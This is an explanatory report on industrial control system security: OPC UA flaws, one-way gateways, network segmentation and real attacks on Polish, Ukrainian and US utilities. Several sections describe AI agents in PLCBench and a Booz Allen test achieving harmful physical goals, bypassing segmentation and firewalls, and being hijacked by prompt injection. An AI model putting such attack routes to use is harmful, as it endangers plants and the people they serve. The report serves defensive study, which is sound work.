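A permission check is reliable only if the server knows who sent the request. Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer (2025), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OPC UA*, examined whether the protocol guarantees this. They condensed 528 pages of the specification into a mathematical model and analysed it with ProVerif, a program that tries to prove a security guarantee and, if the guarantee fails, produces an attack where it can. The attacker in their model controls the network, can read, alter, delay and insert messages, and in some versions has also stolen keys. One guarantee they tested was that when a server accepts a request as coming from a certain user on a certain machine, that user sent it from that machine.

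Researchers found eight new weaknesses in version 1.05 of OPC UA, six of which also affect version 1.04. The flaws are in the specification, so even a well-configured product that follows it faithfully can have them.

One of the eight requires no stolen key. OPC UA lets one user hand an open session to another, for instance at a change of shift. If an attacker delays the first user's last request until after the handover, the server treats it as the second user's. At the utility, a trainee might send a change to the control program that the server should refuse. If the request arrived after an engineer had taken over the session, the server would apply the engineer's rights and record the engineer's name in its log.

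The OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, responded with new rules. Servers are to finish outstanding requests under the first user's rights, and clients should open a new session for work that needs higher privileges. According to Diemunsch and colleagues, the rules prevent this privilege escalation, but the server can still attribute a request to the wrong user. Such misattribution matters for separation of duty, which depends on knowing who prepared each change.

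Most of the other weaknesses require a stolen key. In one, an attacker with the private keys of a server and one client machine can impersonate an honest user, even a user who logs in with a smart card on a different, uncompromised machine. The Foundation accepted this risk for now because the fix would break compatibility with systems already in use.

In another, an attacker with a client machine's key takes over a user's session when the connection signs messages but does not encrypt them. The Foundation decided to turn off the signing-only mode by default. But some plants need that mode so that monitoring equipment can read the traffic, and a firewall that filters by operation also needs to read it. As with Modbus, encrypting the messages makes it harder for anything outside the controller to tell a read from a write.

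Diemunsch and colleagues also proved that the corrected version keeps encrypted requests and replies secret in nearly all the configurations they modelled. When the server checked its clients' certificates and no key had been stolen, the only failure they found was the handover problem.

### What AI agents did with writable controllers

*PLCBench*, published in August 2026, shows what can happen when nothing enforces the difference between reading and writing. The researchers connected four commercial controllers, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulated processes. They gave an AI agent a controller's network address, a description of the process, access to limited measurements from it, and a harmful goal, such as holding a tank's level above 85%. The agent had to work out which protocol the controller used and which values mattered, within 100 actions and one hour.

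The tests used four processes and five AI models. Each combination of model, controller and process ran three times, for 240 runs in all. A program scored each run from network and process records that the agent could not see.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data | 142 |
| Made a write that the controller accepted | 141 |
| Wrote to a value that the process uses | 137 |
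| Held an abnormal condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The close match between reads and writes shows that, in such a set-up, an agent that has learned to read a controller has learned most of what it needs to write to it. The match is weak evidence about protected controllers, because the controllers tested were writable by design and the researchers had told the agents to cause harm.

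Unfamiliar protocols were the largest obstacle, stopping 98 runs before a valid read. Agents read data in all 60 runs on the Siemens controller and in 58 of 60 on the Schneider controller, which used Modbus, but in only 12 of 60 on each of the other two. When the four processes ran on a software controller that used Modbus, all 60 runs reached a relevant write, and 30 sustained the harmful condition. An obscure protocol therefore slows an agent down but does not limit what it is permitted to do, and the delay will probably shrink as models improve.

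GPT 5.5 sustained the harmful condition in 38 of its 48 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 pairings of controller and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts with only 9 of them.

Even after a relevant write, 62 of 137 runs fell short of the final goal, because the control program or the process worked against them. The table shows how this varied:

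| Simulated process | Runs with a relevant write | Runs that sustained the harmful condition |
|---|---|---|
| Level of a single tank | 34 | 25 |
| Temperature of a heated process | 36 | 20 |
| Level and temperature together | 34 | 19 |
| Four connected tanks | 33 | 11 |

The single tank most closely resembles the utility's. Its program forced the level down only at 90%, while the harmful condition began at 85%. In a tank 5 metres high, those levels are 4.5 and 4.25 metres, so an agent could hold the water in the 25 centimetres between them without triggering the protection. The four connected tanks were harder because the agent had to keep one very full and another about half full at the same time.

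In a further comparison, agents sustained the harmful condition more often when the researchers gave them additional process measurements and details of the control loop. The comparison covered three of the processes and the two controllers that agents could already read reliably, with 90 matched runs in each condition. The extra data made no difference to how often agents found or read the controller. But among the runs that made a relevant write, the share that sustained the harmful condition rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89).

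A service that diagnoses faults has good reason to see detailed measurements, but those measurements would also help anyone who took over the service to use any command rights it had effectively. A utility therefore has more reason to withhold command rights from the service with the most detailed data than from a simpler one.

The experiment used simulated processes with one controller each, so it didn't measure damage to equipment or effects across a whole plant. No operators were present to intervene. Each of the four commercial controllers used a different protocol, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of the protocol from that of the device. The researchers recommend restricting who can connect, checking writes against the state of the process, keeping safety mechanisms off the writable interface, and separating detailed monitoring from permission to write, but they tested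 none of these defences.

### Monitoring software that could also write

In a joint advisory on Siemens S7 controllers, NSA and other agencies describe attackers exploiting the weak separation between reading and writing (AA26-231A, 19 August 2026, according to Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*). The attackers' fake monitoring tools could read and write a controller's memory, configuration data and control program, although legitimate monitoring normally needs only the right to view data. If an owner had approved such a tool because it displayed readings, the attackers would also have gained the right to command and configure the controller.

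The agencies describe reconnaissance and preparation rather than damage already done. The attackers searched for controllers exposed to the internet, used default or weak logins, and read and wrote blocks of data, possibly to test what they could do. The targets included controller models that run safety functions. Siemens counts the agencies' warning as one of a series, since an advisory of 7 April 2026 had already named its controllers as possible targets.

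These controllers have a partial separation of their own. An engineer can set a password and a protection level, and the agencies recommend both. However, write protection and read/write protection guard the control program and the hardware configuration. A client without the password can still command equipment by writing process values, such as a setpoint, as an operator's console does. A forecasting service that connects directly to such a controller would therefore need something else to block its writes. The agencies also advise restricting the programming software to authorised engineering workstations and watching for connections from other machines.

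Separate rights also make misuse easier to spot. Staff may not notice one more write at a plant where engineers and operators write to controllers every day. But a service that only has the right to view data should never try to write, so a single attempt is reason enough to investigate.

The utility can check the separation before it connects an AI service. An engineer uses the service's own account and machine to try to change a spare value that the process doesn't use. If the value changes, the service has more than a view right, even if the access matrix lists only that. A refusal is weaker evidence that the service can only view data, particularly with OPC UA, where the server may protect one node and leave the next one writable. The engineer would need to check the permissions on the setpoint, the control program and the pump's methods individually.

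## How can data leave a plant without opening a way in?

A service that only reads still has to send the plant a request for each reading. Some machine in the plant has to accept and process that request, and an attacker who takes over the service can send a different message instead. The utility can put more machines between the service and the controller, or use hardware that can only carry data out.

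### Four ways to feed the service

Suppose the utility's forecasting service runs on a vendor's servers and an attacker fully controls it. In the simplest design, the service polls the controller directly, so the attacker can send the controller anything the network lets through. On classic Modbus, that includes write commands unless a protocol-aware firewall drops them.

In the second design, the service queries the live historian, which sits inside the plant and polls the controller. The service no longer needs its own connection to the controller, but the attacker can send queries that overload the historian or exploit a flaw in its software. Taking over the historian would give the attacker a machine that already exchanges messages with the controller.

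The third design puts a copy of the historian in a buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the plant and the outside. The service queries only the copy. If the copy fetches readings from the live historian, the plant must accept connections from it. An attacker then has the same route in as in the second design, but must take over the copy first. If the live historian pushes the readings out instead, a firewall can refuse every connection that starts outside the plant.

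Pushing data out is safer than polling for it, but it doesn't make the traffic one-way. An outbound connection is one that a machine in the plant starts, and most carry messages both ways once open. The copy has to acknowledge what it receives, and a compromised copy could send back malformed data that exploits a flaw in the sending software. A program in the plant could also contact a vendor's server every minute to ask for instructions, and the firewall would register only an outbound connection.

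The fourth design uses a one-way gateway, which has no physical means of carrying a message back.

| Design | What normally enters the plant | What a fully compromised service could send back |
|---|---|---|
| Direct polling | Requests to the controller | Any request the firewall and controller accept, possibly including writes |
| Live historian | Queries to the historian | Harmful queries, and then commands through the historian if it is taken over |
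| Historian copy, filled by pushing | Acknowledgements and replies from the copy | Nothing directly, but malformed replies if the copy is taken over too |
| One-way gateway | Nothing | Nothing over this link |

A plant can combine the last two designs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, with agencies from six other countries, recommends this in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026). The plant copies its historian into the buffer network over a one-way link, and office systems query the copy through a web interface that requires strong authentication. Modbus and similar protocols stay on isolated networks inside the plant.

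### How a one-way gateway works

A one-way link needs very little equipment. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* mentions that clipping the return wire on a pair of serial cables would produce a simple one. Commercial gateways often use optical fibre. An ordinary fibre connection has one strand for each direction, but the product in NCC Group's *Harden your industrial control systems (ICS)* (2023) uses a single strand, with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the outer end.

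Most ordinary software cannot use a one-way link unaided because it relies on TCP, a protocol that delivers data complete and in order by having the two machines confirm each step. To open a TCP connection, one machine sends a request, the other replies, and the first confirms the reply. Over a one-way link the reply never arrives, so the historian could never send a reading. A connection that was already open would fail too, because TCP resends anything the other side has not acknowledged and eventually gives up. Cogent DataHub's *How to Access Process Data Through a Data Diode* explains that OPC UA and MQTT, another common protocol for sending readings, also normally depend on replies that the link blocks.

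The solution is to place a proxy, a computer that stands in for the missing partner, on each side of the link:

1. The historian opens a normal TCP connection to the inner proxy, which is inside the plant and acknowledges every reading.
2. The inner proxy extracts the readings, numbers them and sends them across the link using a protocol such as UDP, which needs no reply.
3. The outer proxy puts the readings back in order and discards duplicates.
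4. The outer proxy passes them to a copy of the historian, which the AI service queries in the normal way.

The acknowledgement in the first step shows only that the inner proxy has the reading. Nobody in the plant can learn through the gateway whether the reading reached the other side. The outer proxy can detect a gap in the numbering but cannot request the missing reading. Gateways therefore send data more than once, or add error-correcting data that lets the outer proxy rebuild what was lost. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, describes both methods and warns that some loss is still possible.

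### Loss and delay in the utility's readings

Suppose the historian sends a record of the tank's level and flows every 10 seconds, or 8,640 records a day. Each record fits in one packet, and the link loses one packet in 1,000 at random. If the gateway sends every record *n* times, the expected number of records lost in a day is

8,640 × 0.001^*n*.

With one copy of each record, the utility loses about nine records a day. With two copies it loses one about every 116 days, and with three, one about every 317 years.

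Those figures are too optimistic because real losses tend to come in bursts. Sending the copies some time apart helps. Suppose the gateway sends each record immediately and again 60 seconds later, and the outer proxy stops receiving for 30 seconds. Three records lose their first copy, but their second copies arrive a minute later. If the outer proxy is down for 10 minutes, 54 of the 60 records from that period lose both copies, and the other six arrive late.

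The gateway can fill the gap by resending the whole day's records every midnight. At 100 bytes each, they total 864 kilobytes and take less than a second to send at 10 megabits a second, the lowest speed that OT Security Notes gives for these devices. If each record gives only the water pumped since the previous one, the 54 lost records leave 13.5 cubic metres out of the day's total until midnight, at a pumping rate of 90 cubic metres an hour. But if the records give the meter's running total, the next one to arrive corrects the figure.

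This matters little for a forecast of tomorrow's demand but more for an alarm. At its fastest, the tank's water level would rise 30 centimetres during the 10-minute outage, and the outside copy would not show the rise. The utility should keep its high-water alarm inside the plant, where it doesn't depend on the gateway. The detector for a fault that can wreck a machine in seconds should likewise be close to the machine.

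### A physical limit compared with a firewall rule

A firewall can also be set to let data out and nothing in. NCSC says the simplest form of one-way traffic is UDP combined with network rules, and suggests considering hardware controls where the threat or risk is high. A firewall's restriction can be undone in software, without changing any hardware. *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* calls a firewall's software rules its greatest strength and its greatest weakness. An engineer might open a port for a vendor's visit and forget to close it, or an attacker might steal the administrator's password and open one. Whoever administers the firewall in effect has the right to configure the plant's boundary.

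Nobody can reprogram a one-way gateway to carry data both ways, as the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance points out, because the limit is in the hardware. Somebody would have to go to the plant and rewire it. The owner can therefore conclude that neither the AI model nor the outer proxy can send a message into the plant through the gateway, without knowing how the model behaves or whether the proxy has a flaw.

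The device guarantees one-way flow only on its own link. As with a firewall, traffic can bypass it, for instance over a maintenance network connected to both proxies. NCSC also stresses that the device ensures only the direction of the data, so a false sensor reading passes through like any other.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

In their guidance on AI in OT, published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners similarly encourage designs that push data out of the OT network, so that an AI system can use the data without persistent access to the plant. They also accept brokered designs, in which an intermediary passes the data on. Either way, the agencies prefer to export only the features or summaries that the AI system needs. For data that has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers", holding areas where the plant records what passes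 through.

For the utility, this could mean exporting hourly demand and tank levels but keeping the control program and network diagrams inside. According to the guidance, such engineering documents are especially valuable to attackers.

The word "persistent" may allow a vendor's service to connect for an hour with the utility's approval, but it rules out a standing login. The guidance also doesn't require hardware, so a utility could follow it with a firewall and a historian copy. NSA's (2025) summary of the guidance recommends pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate".

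One of the agencies' examples is a predictive maintenance system that has read-only access to the plant's data output and recommends when to take equipment out of service. Several checks surround it:

- A statistical test flags unusual values in the downtime it predicts.
- Dashboards show operators how well it is performing.
- A log records the time, inputs and outputs of its work.
- Testers regularly attack it to look for weaknesses.
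- Network controls restrict where it can send data.

The agencies would ideally put those dashboards on the operators' existing consoles. This is awkward if the AI system is outside a one-way gateway, because its results would have to come back into the plant to reach those consoles. The utility could instead give operators a separate screen connected to the outside network. That keeps the gateway one-way but gives operators one more display to watch.

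In their guidance, the agencies are more cautious about AI that acts on equipment. They advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop because of concerns about safety and delay, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Recommendations from a passive system can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes. Where AI actively updates control logic, the agencies recommend adding points where a person can intervene, triggered for instance by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. They also recommend that plants be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. At the utility, the fallback would be the ordinary control rule.

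This advice limits autonomous control but does not prohibit it, and following the document is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. NCSC presents its 2026 principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. A utility that wants its AI vendor to follow either document should therefore put the relevant terms in the contract. CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can run on the plant's premises or without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud.

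### One-way links in US nuclear plants

US nuclear plants work under stricter rules. The main one, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (10 CFR 73.54), requires plants to provide "high assurance" that they have adequately protected their safety, security and emergency systems against cyberattack. Plants must use several layers of defence and submit a security plan to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for approval, but the rule doesn't mention one-way links.

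Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes an approach that U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff consider acceptable. *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, the NRC's 2022 draft of the guide's first revision, gives an example with five security levels. The numbering runs opposite to the Purdue model's, with safety systems at Level 4, the most protected. Data may flow only one way from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. This is preferably enforced in hardware, with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the less secure side. An AI service at Level 2 could therefore receive readings from the reactor's systems but could not use the same links to query them.

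The draft also says that a plant should by default refuse communication that starts at a lower level and goes to a higher one, and should allow exceptions only with a full justification and a risk analysis. This rule is hard to reconcile with the one-way flow in the same list. A plant that granted an exception would have to show that it had not created a way around the gateway.

Even in this setting, a one-way gateway alone is not adequate protection, according to the draft. An attacker could bypass it through a tampered product from a supplier, a portable drive, a wireless connection or physical access to the equipment. The plant therefore also needs controls to detect and recover from unauthorised changes behind the gateway.

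NRC issued the final version of the revised guide in February 2023. Plants do not have to follow the guide and can propose another method. NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) reports that plants typically base their plans on either Guide 5.71 or an industry guide that NRC has endorsed, and that both list 147 security controls. Each plant must then maintain its NRC-approved plan, so a one-way link in that plan is much harder to drop than a voluntary one.

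The rules may become less prescriptive. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed moving the commission's security regulations, including those on cybersecurity, towards criteria based on performance and risk. The commission also released a draft second revision of Guide 5.71 that month, according to NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), and took public comments on the proposal until 27 July. Plants might still choose one-way links under performance-based rules, because few other controls are as easy to verify.

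### What a one-way link costs

The AI service can use only the data that the plant's owner has chosen to send. If the utility's pump starts to vibrate and the service needs readings every second instead of every 10 seconds, it can't request them, so someone in the plant has to change what the historian exports. This slows an investigation, but it also prevents a compromised service from collecting more data than the owner chose to release.

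Results are also harder to use, because they can't return through the gateway. An operator can read the forecast on an outside screen and enter a new setpoint by hand, which is practical once a day but not once a minute. A service that continually adjusts equipment needs some path into the plant. EPRI, a research organisation for the electric power industry, describes a stricter separation, with no direct feedback from monitoring to operations. In that arrangement, the plant also designs its operating tasks so that staff don't rely on monitoring data that nobody has evaluated.

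Software updates also have to get into the plant. Under NRC's draft, a plant may update equipment behind a gateway if it uses several different measures to ensure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way. In practice, staff may carry the update in on a portable drive, and an infected drive could bring in malware that the gateway would have blocked.

Remote support is harder to combine with a one-way link, because a vendor's engineer repairing a controller remotely has to send it commands. NCSC recommends routing such sessions through an intermediary in the buffer network and opening the connection only when needed. This is a reasonable compromise, but during the session the plant depends on passwords, software and supervision for its security. The utility could avoid this dependence by having the engineer travel to the site, though the repair would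 take longer.

Adding a second one-way gateway that points inward creates a two-way connection. If the AI service sends requests in through one gateway and receives answers through the other, an attacker who controls the service can send harmful requests the same way. Separating the two directions does have a benefit. According to New Zealand's government security manual, published by GCSB, it makes it harder for an attacker to use the same route to launch an attack and to take information out. But NCSC calls a pair of opposite links an "anti-pattern" when software on the trusted side processes the untrusted messages and coordinates the exchange. Where data must travel both ways, NCSC points to more elaborate systems that include hardware checks on the structure of incoming messages before the plant's software handles them.

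Despite these drawbacks, a one-way gateway is useful during an attack. A utility that learns of an intrusion in its office network may have to cut every ordinary connection to the plant, including those that carry data people outside rely on. NCSC advises that a plant may be able to keep a one-way link running while it disconnects the rest. The forecasting service would still receive tank levels, and staff could check that the values stayed within their expected range.

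## How far does a compromise spread through a divided network?

A one-way gateway protects only its own link. Operators, engineers and vendors still need connections that carry commands, and an intruder who takes over one computer can try each of those connections in turn. How far the intruder gets depends on which machines can reach each other and which logins they accept.

### Zones, conduits and jump hosts

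IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, describes a plant's network as zones and conduits. A zone is a group of devices with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between two zones. At the water utility, the office computers could form one zone, and the console, historian, engineering workstation and controllers another. A firewall on the conduit between them would pass only the traffic the utility has listed. Engineers call this division segmentation.

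CISA (2026) named zones and conduits as a key focus when it published its guide to zero trust in OT in April. The guide advises plants to draw zone boundaries around functions, such as one stage of production or the safety systems, whereas office networks are often divided by department or application. Each zone should also depend as little as possible on outside networks. A console that checks operators' passwords against a server in the office would break this rule, because cutting the office connection could lock the operators out.

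A jump host is a hardened computer in the buffer network that every remote user has to go through. An engineer working from home logs in to the jump host first and connects from there to the engineering workstation. CISA strongly recommends one, partly because it puts a login in front of old equipment that has none. The jump host should require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Some products also record each session and limit when people can connect.

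A jump host gives little protection if it accepts office passwords. Many organisations keep their accounts in a directory, a server that checks logins for all the computers that rely on it. CISA advises against linking the office and plant directories directly, and says that a plant using Microsoft's Active Directory should keep it entirely separate from the office's. An engineer then has two accounts, and a password stolen from the office won't work in the plant unless the engineer used it for both accounts.

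The guide allows more account sharing inside the control room, where several operators may use one login. A plant can reduce the risk with locked doors and a procedure for staff who leave. However, the log of a shared account can't show which operator acted, so it can't support separation of duty.

### Which equipment can a stolen office account command?

One tank and one pump are too few to show how a compromise spreads, so suppose the utility also has a treatment building and a booster station, for a total of three controllers and five pieces of equipment. The tank controller runs the inlet pump, the treatment controller runs a chlorine doser and a filter valve, and the booster controller runs two pumps that push water uphill. All three controllers use classic Modbus and carry out any write request that reaches them.

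The network can be drawn as a graph in which each computer or controller is a point. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first machine can log in to the second or send it commands that it will carry out. An arrow requires a network path and, unless the second machine accepts commands from anybody, a working login. An attacker can follow one arrow after another, so all equipment that can be reached by following arrows from the compromised machine is at risk.

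Suppose an attacker is using the operations manager's stolen account on an office computer. On the utility's original network, which is flat (every machine can reach every other), the manager's one password opens email, the console and the engineering workstation. After the network is divided, the manager has a separate plant account that requires a second factor, which the attacker doesn't have.

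| Arrow | Flat network, shared logins | Divided network, separate logins |
|---|---|---|
| Office computer → controllers | Open, no login needed | No path |
| Office computer → console | Open with the office login | No path |
| Office computer → engineering workstation | Open with the office login | No path |
| Office computer → historian | Open with the office login | Only to a copy in the buffer network |
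| Office computer → jump host | No jump host | Path exists, but needs the plant login and second factor |
| Jump host → engineering workstation | No jump host | Open with the plant login |
| Console and workstation → controllers | Open | Open |

If the utility has 40 office computers and 6 plant machines, the flat network has 240 possible connections from office to plant. Once the network is divided, only the jump host can open a connection into the plant, and only to the engineering workstation. The live historian pushes its readings out of the plant.

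The equipment that the stolen account can command changes as follows:

| Arrangement | Equipment open to commands |
|---|---|
| Flat network, shared logins | Inlet pump, chlorine doser, filter valve, both booster pumps |
| Flat network, separate logins | The same five |
| Divided network, shared logins | The same five |
| Divided network, separate logins | None |
| Divided network, separate logins, one forgotten vendor link | The same five |
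| As above, with each controller in its own zone | Both booster pumps |

Separate logins alone don't stop the attacker from commanding equipment here, because the controllers accept commands sent straight to them and require no login. Dividing the network alone doesn't work either if the jump host and workstation accept the manager's office password without a second factor. The utility has to make both changes to block the attacker's commands. Even then, the attacker can read the historian's copy and tamper with whatever the office computers hold.

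An AI agent that handles office email also has an office account. An attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection starts from the same point on the graph as one with the stolen account and can follow the same arrows.

The forgotten link is a cellular modem that the supplier of the booster pumps wired to the pumps' controller some years ago. The supplier also installed a support program on an office computer. The support contract has ended, but the modem still works and isn't on any drawing. The attacker opens the support program and reaches the booster controller through the modem. Some controllers run a full operating system and can relay an intruder's messages to other machines. If the booster controller is one of these, the attacker can use it to command the other two. The firewall and the jump host work as intended, but none of this traffic goes through them.

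Putting each controller in its own zone limits the damage. The console and workstation can still open connections to all three controllers, but no controller can open a connection out of its zone, so the attacker controls only the two booster pumps. CISA calls this finer division microsegmentation. CISA's other examples include separating safety systems from ordinary controls and setting read and write permissions on individual data points. The utility would pay for three more firewalls, each of which could fail and cut the operators off from a controller.

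### Attacks in Ukraine, Poland and the United States

The real attacks below followed similar paths. The Polish cases come from two reports by CERT Polska, one of the country's national response teams: the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, and the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August.

| Target | Entry point | Missing separation | Physical result |
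|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian electricity distributors, December 2015 | Office networks | Stolen logins also gave remote access to the controls | Part of the grid shut down |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 29 December 2025 | Internet-facing firewalls without a second factor | One device was both the entrance and the divider | Remote control lost, generation unaffected |
| Large Polish heat and power plant, same day | Internet-facing remote access without a second factor | Stored logins opened the jump host | None |
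| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, same day | A wind farm, then a private mobile network | Devices on the mobile network could reach each other | Turbine and water treatment stopped |
| US water utilities, from 27 July 2026 | Internet-exposed controllers | Nothing between the internet and the controller | Water operations degraded at some utilities |

The Ukrainian attack is the classic case of an office compromise that reached the grid. The intruders stole staff logins from the distributors' office networks, logged in to the control systems remotely and opened circuit breakers. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that the attack affected 250,000 people. Staff restored power within hours, largely by closing the breakers by hand at the substations.

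Ten years later, an attacker struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. At each site, one device served as both firewall and remote-access point. Many sites had divided their networks into subnets, but the attacker had administrator rights on the device that enforced the division and could reach every subnet. CERT Polska also found that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen login could have given access to many of them. Once inside, the attacker used factory-set passwords to disable equipment. Some operator computers had a different administrator password, which the attacker tried and failed to break, and those computers escaped damage.

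The farms kept generating, but the grid operators could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska judged that the attacker had enough access to risk disrupting generation, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. Polish grid operators typically require their link to a farm's controls to pass through a simple serial cable. This further separation probably helped, because it makes it harder to attack the operator's own network from a compromised farm.

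At the large heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, the attacker used the jump host. Some users' remote-access settings included stored logins for it, so the attacker could enter without typing another password. From there the attacker moved to other machines the same way legitimate staff did, which avoided suspicion. Security software stopped a data-destroying program that had already started on more than 100 machines, and the heat supply continued.

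The first signs of an intruder at this plant appeared between March and May 2025, and in July somebody copied its whole directory of accounts. CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that this was the same attacker who was active there late in the year. If it was, the plant had months to act on the warning signs.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, had a real counterpart to the utility's forgotten modem: a cellular modem on one of its controllers, used to communicate with the grid operator over a private mobile network. The network's settings let any device connect to any other, and the attacker had already entered a wind farm that used the same network. The attacker reached the plant's controller from the wind farm, logged in with a factory-set password and used the controller to get into the rest of the plant. The attacker also tried to log in to the plant's firewall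 on two occasions, without success.

After a week of exploring, the attacker stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. Staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., while the attacker was still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity. The plant at first blamed a contractor's mistake because maintenance was under way.

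CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to reach a plant through a private mobile network, and found that the same permissive settings are common in Poland. It recommends blocking connections between devices on such a network and, where the plant's operator can't check the settings, trusting the network no more than the internet. A graph of only the plant's own equipment would not have shown this route, which started at another company's wind farm, so the graph has to include everything that shares a network with the plant.

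CERT Polska attributes the Polish attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while other firms suggest Sandworm, another Russia-linked group, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*.

Separating the office network from the plant network would not have kept out the attackers who hit US water utilities in July 2026, because they could reach the controllers from the internet without an office account. The FBI (2026) received reports from utilities in at least seven states and had seen the attacks only on two older series of Rockwell controllers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* that a coordinated intrusion knocked out controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water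 and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) notes that the targets included organisations with mature security programmes.

In an earlier campaign against US controllers, attackers also changed the data on operators' screens and tampered with controllers' project files, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory first issued in April. A few organisations suffered operational disruption and financial loss. The July attacks may have a different source. DiMolfetta's *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026) reports that a memo sent to the water industry mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence linking Iran to the Minnesota attack.

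### How quickly AI models crossed a divided test network

In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported a test of AI models against a mock factory in its Virginia laboratory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, describes a network isolated from the outside, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers and a robotic arm, arranged in the layered zones of a working factory. The firm set eight attack objectives. It told the models where the subnets began and ended, but gave them no engineering documents, code or guidance on OT. The models needed a person's approval before causing any physical effect.

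In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), AI agents achieved all eight objectives, including moving a mechanical arm. In one run, a model got from the network's perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The perimeter was already compromised at the start, so this figure doesn't include the time an outsider would need to find a way in.

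Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged their activity, but the models often found another route. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. Pogorelec reports that the models relied mostly on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords. The test is therefore good evidence about speed in a network with common weaknesses, but weaker evidence about one with unique passwords and controllers that reject unauthorised writes. *PLCBench* tested a later stage, since its agents began with a controller's address and had no layered network to cross.

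One machine in the factory held open, logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified in both production areas. Anyone who controlled that machine could cross the boundary between the two areas. The utility's console is in a similar position, with arrows to all three controllers. If an attacker takes over the console, putting each controller in its own zone doesn't help, but the utility can limit the damage by denying the console configuration rights.

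Booz Allen sells OT security and zero trust services, so it benefits when customers believe attacks have become faster. It also chose the objectives and built the network, and the 16-minute figure comes from a single run. Outside the laboratory, the security company Dragos reported in May that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations and identify a water-sector system as a route towards OT. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls, according to Pogorelec.

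Whether a 16-minute delay is useful depends on how quickly the defenders act. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes a separate exercise in which a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from its first alert to an approved response. The simulated attacker had taken over all the accounts in the network in six minutes.

Suppose the utility's attacker triggers an alert on entry, reaches the controls 16 minutes later and immediately raises the tank's setpoint to 6 metres. An approved response 45 minutes after the alert would come 29 minutes after the change. By then the water would have risen about 44 centimetres from its starting level of 3 metres, and the operators would still have more than an hour and a half before the tank overflowed. The same response would be too late for faster machinery. It would also be too late if nobody noticed the first alert, which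 the months of warning signs at the large Polish plant suggest can happen.

### Zero trust in a plant

Zero trust is an approach to security in which being inside the network is not enough to give a machine access. The system checks the sender's identity and circumstances on each request, and designers assume that an intruder has already got in somewhere. This suits a plant well, since the Polish attackers gained so much from being inside. But in its guide, CISA calls applying the IT version wholesale to OT "neither reasonable nor feasible", and cites uptime, old equipment and safety as the main obstacles.

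The need for uptime affects the choice between encrypting messages and signing them. Encrypted connections rely on certificates, and an expired one could stop a pump's controller from receiving messages from the console. The guide therefore describes digital signatures as generally safer than full encryption in OT. A signature shows who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, but leaves the content readable, so the plant can keep running if a certificate lapses. CISA does want encryption for data that crosses an outside network, such as a phone company's.

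Old devices also limit what defenders can do. IT departments routinely scan their networks to find out what is connected, but the same scan can knock an old controller offline, so plants mostly identify devices by monitoring network traffic. Most controllers cannot run the kind of security software that saved the large Polish plant, and installing it may breach the manufacturer's warranty. Even on an operator's console, many of these security products are designed for a permanent connection to the vendor's servers. The checking therefore has to happen at the jump host and the firewalls.

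An office can lock an account after several wrong passwords, but a plant can't safely do the same, because an operator who mistypes a password during an emergency still needs to be able to stop the pump. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that work for a limited time and leave a detailed record. Such an account adds another arrow into the plant on the graph, so its use should set off an alarm.

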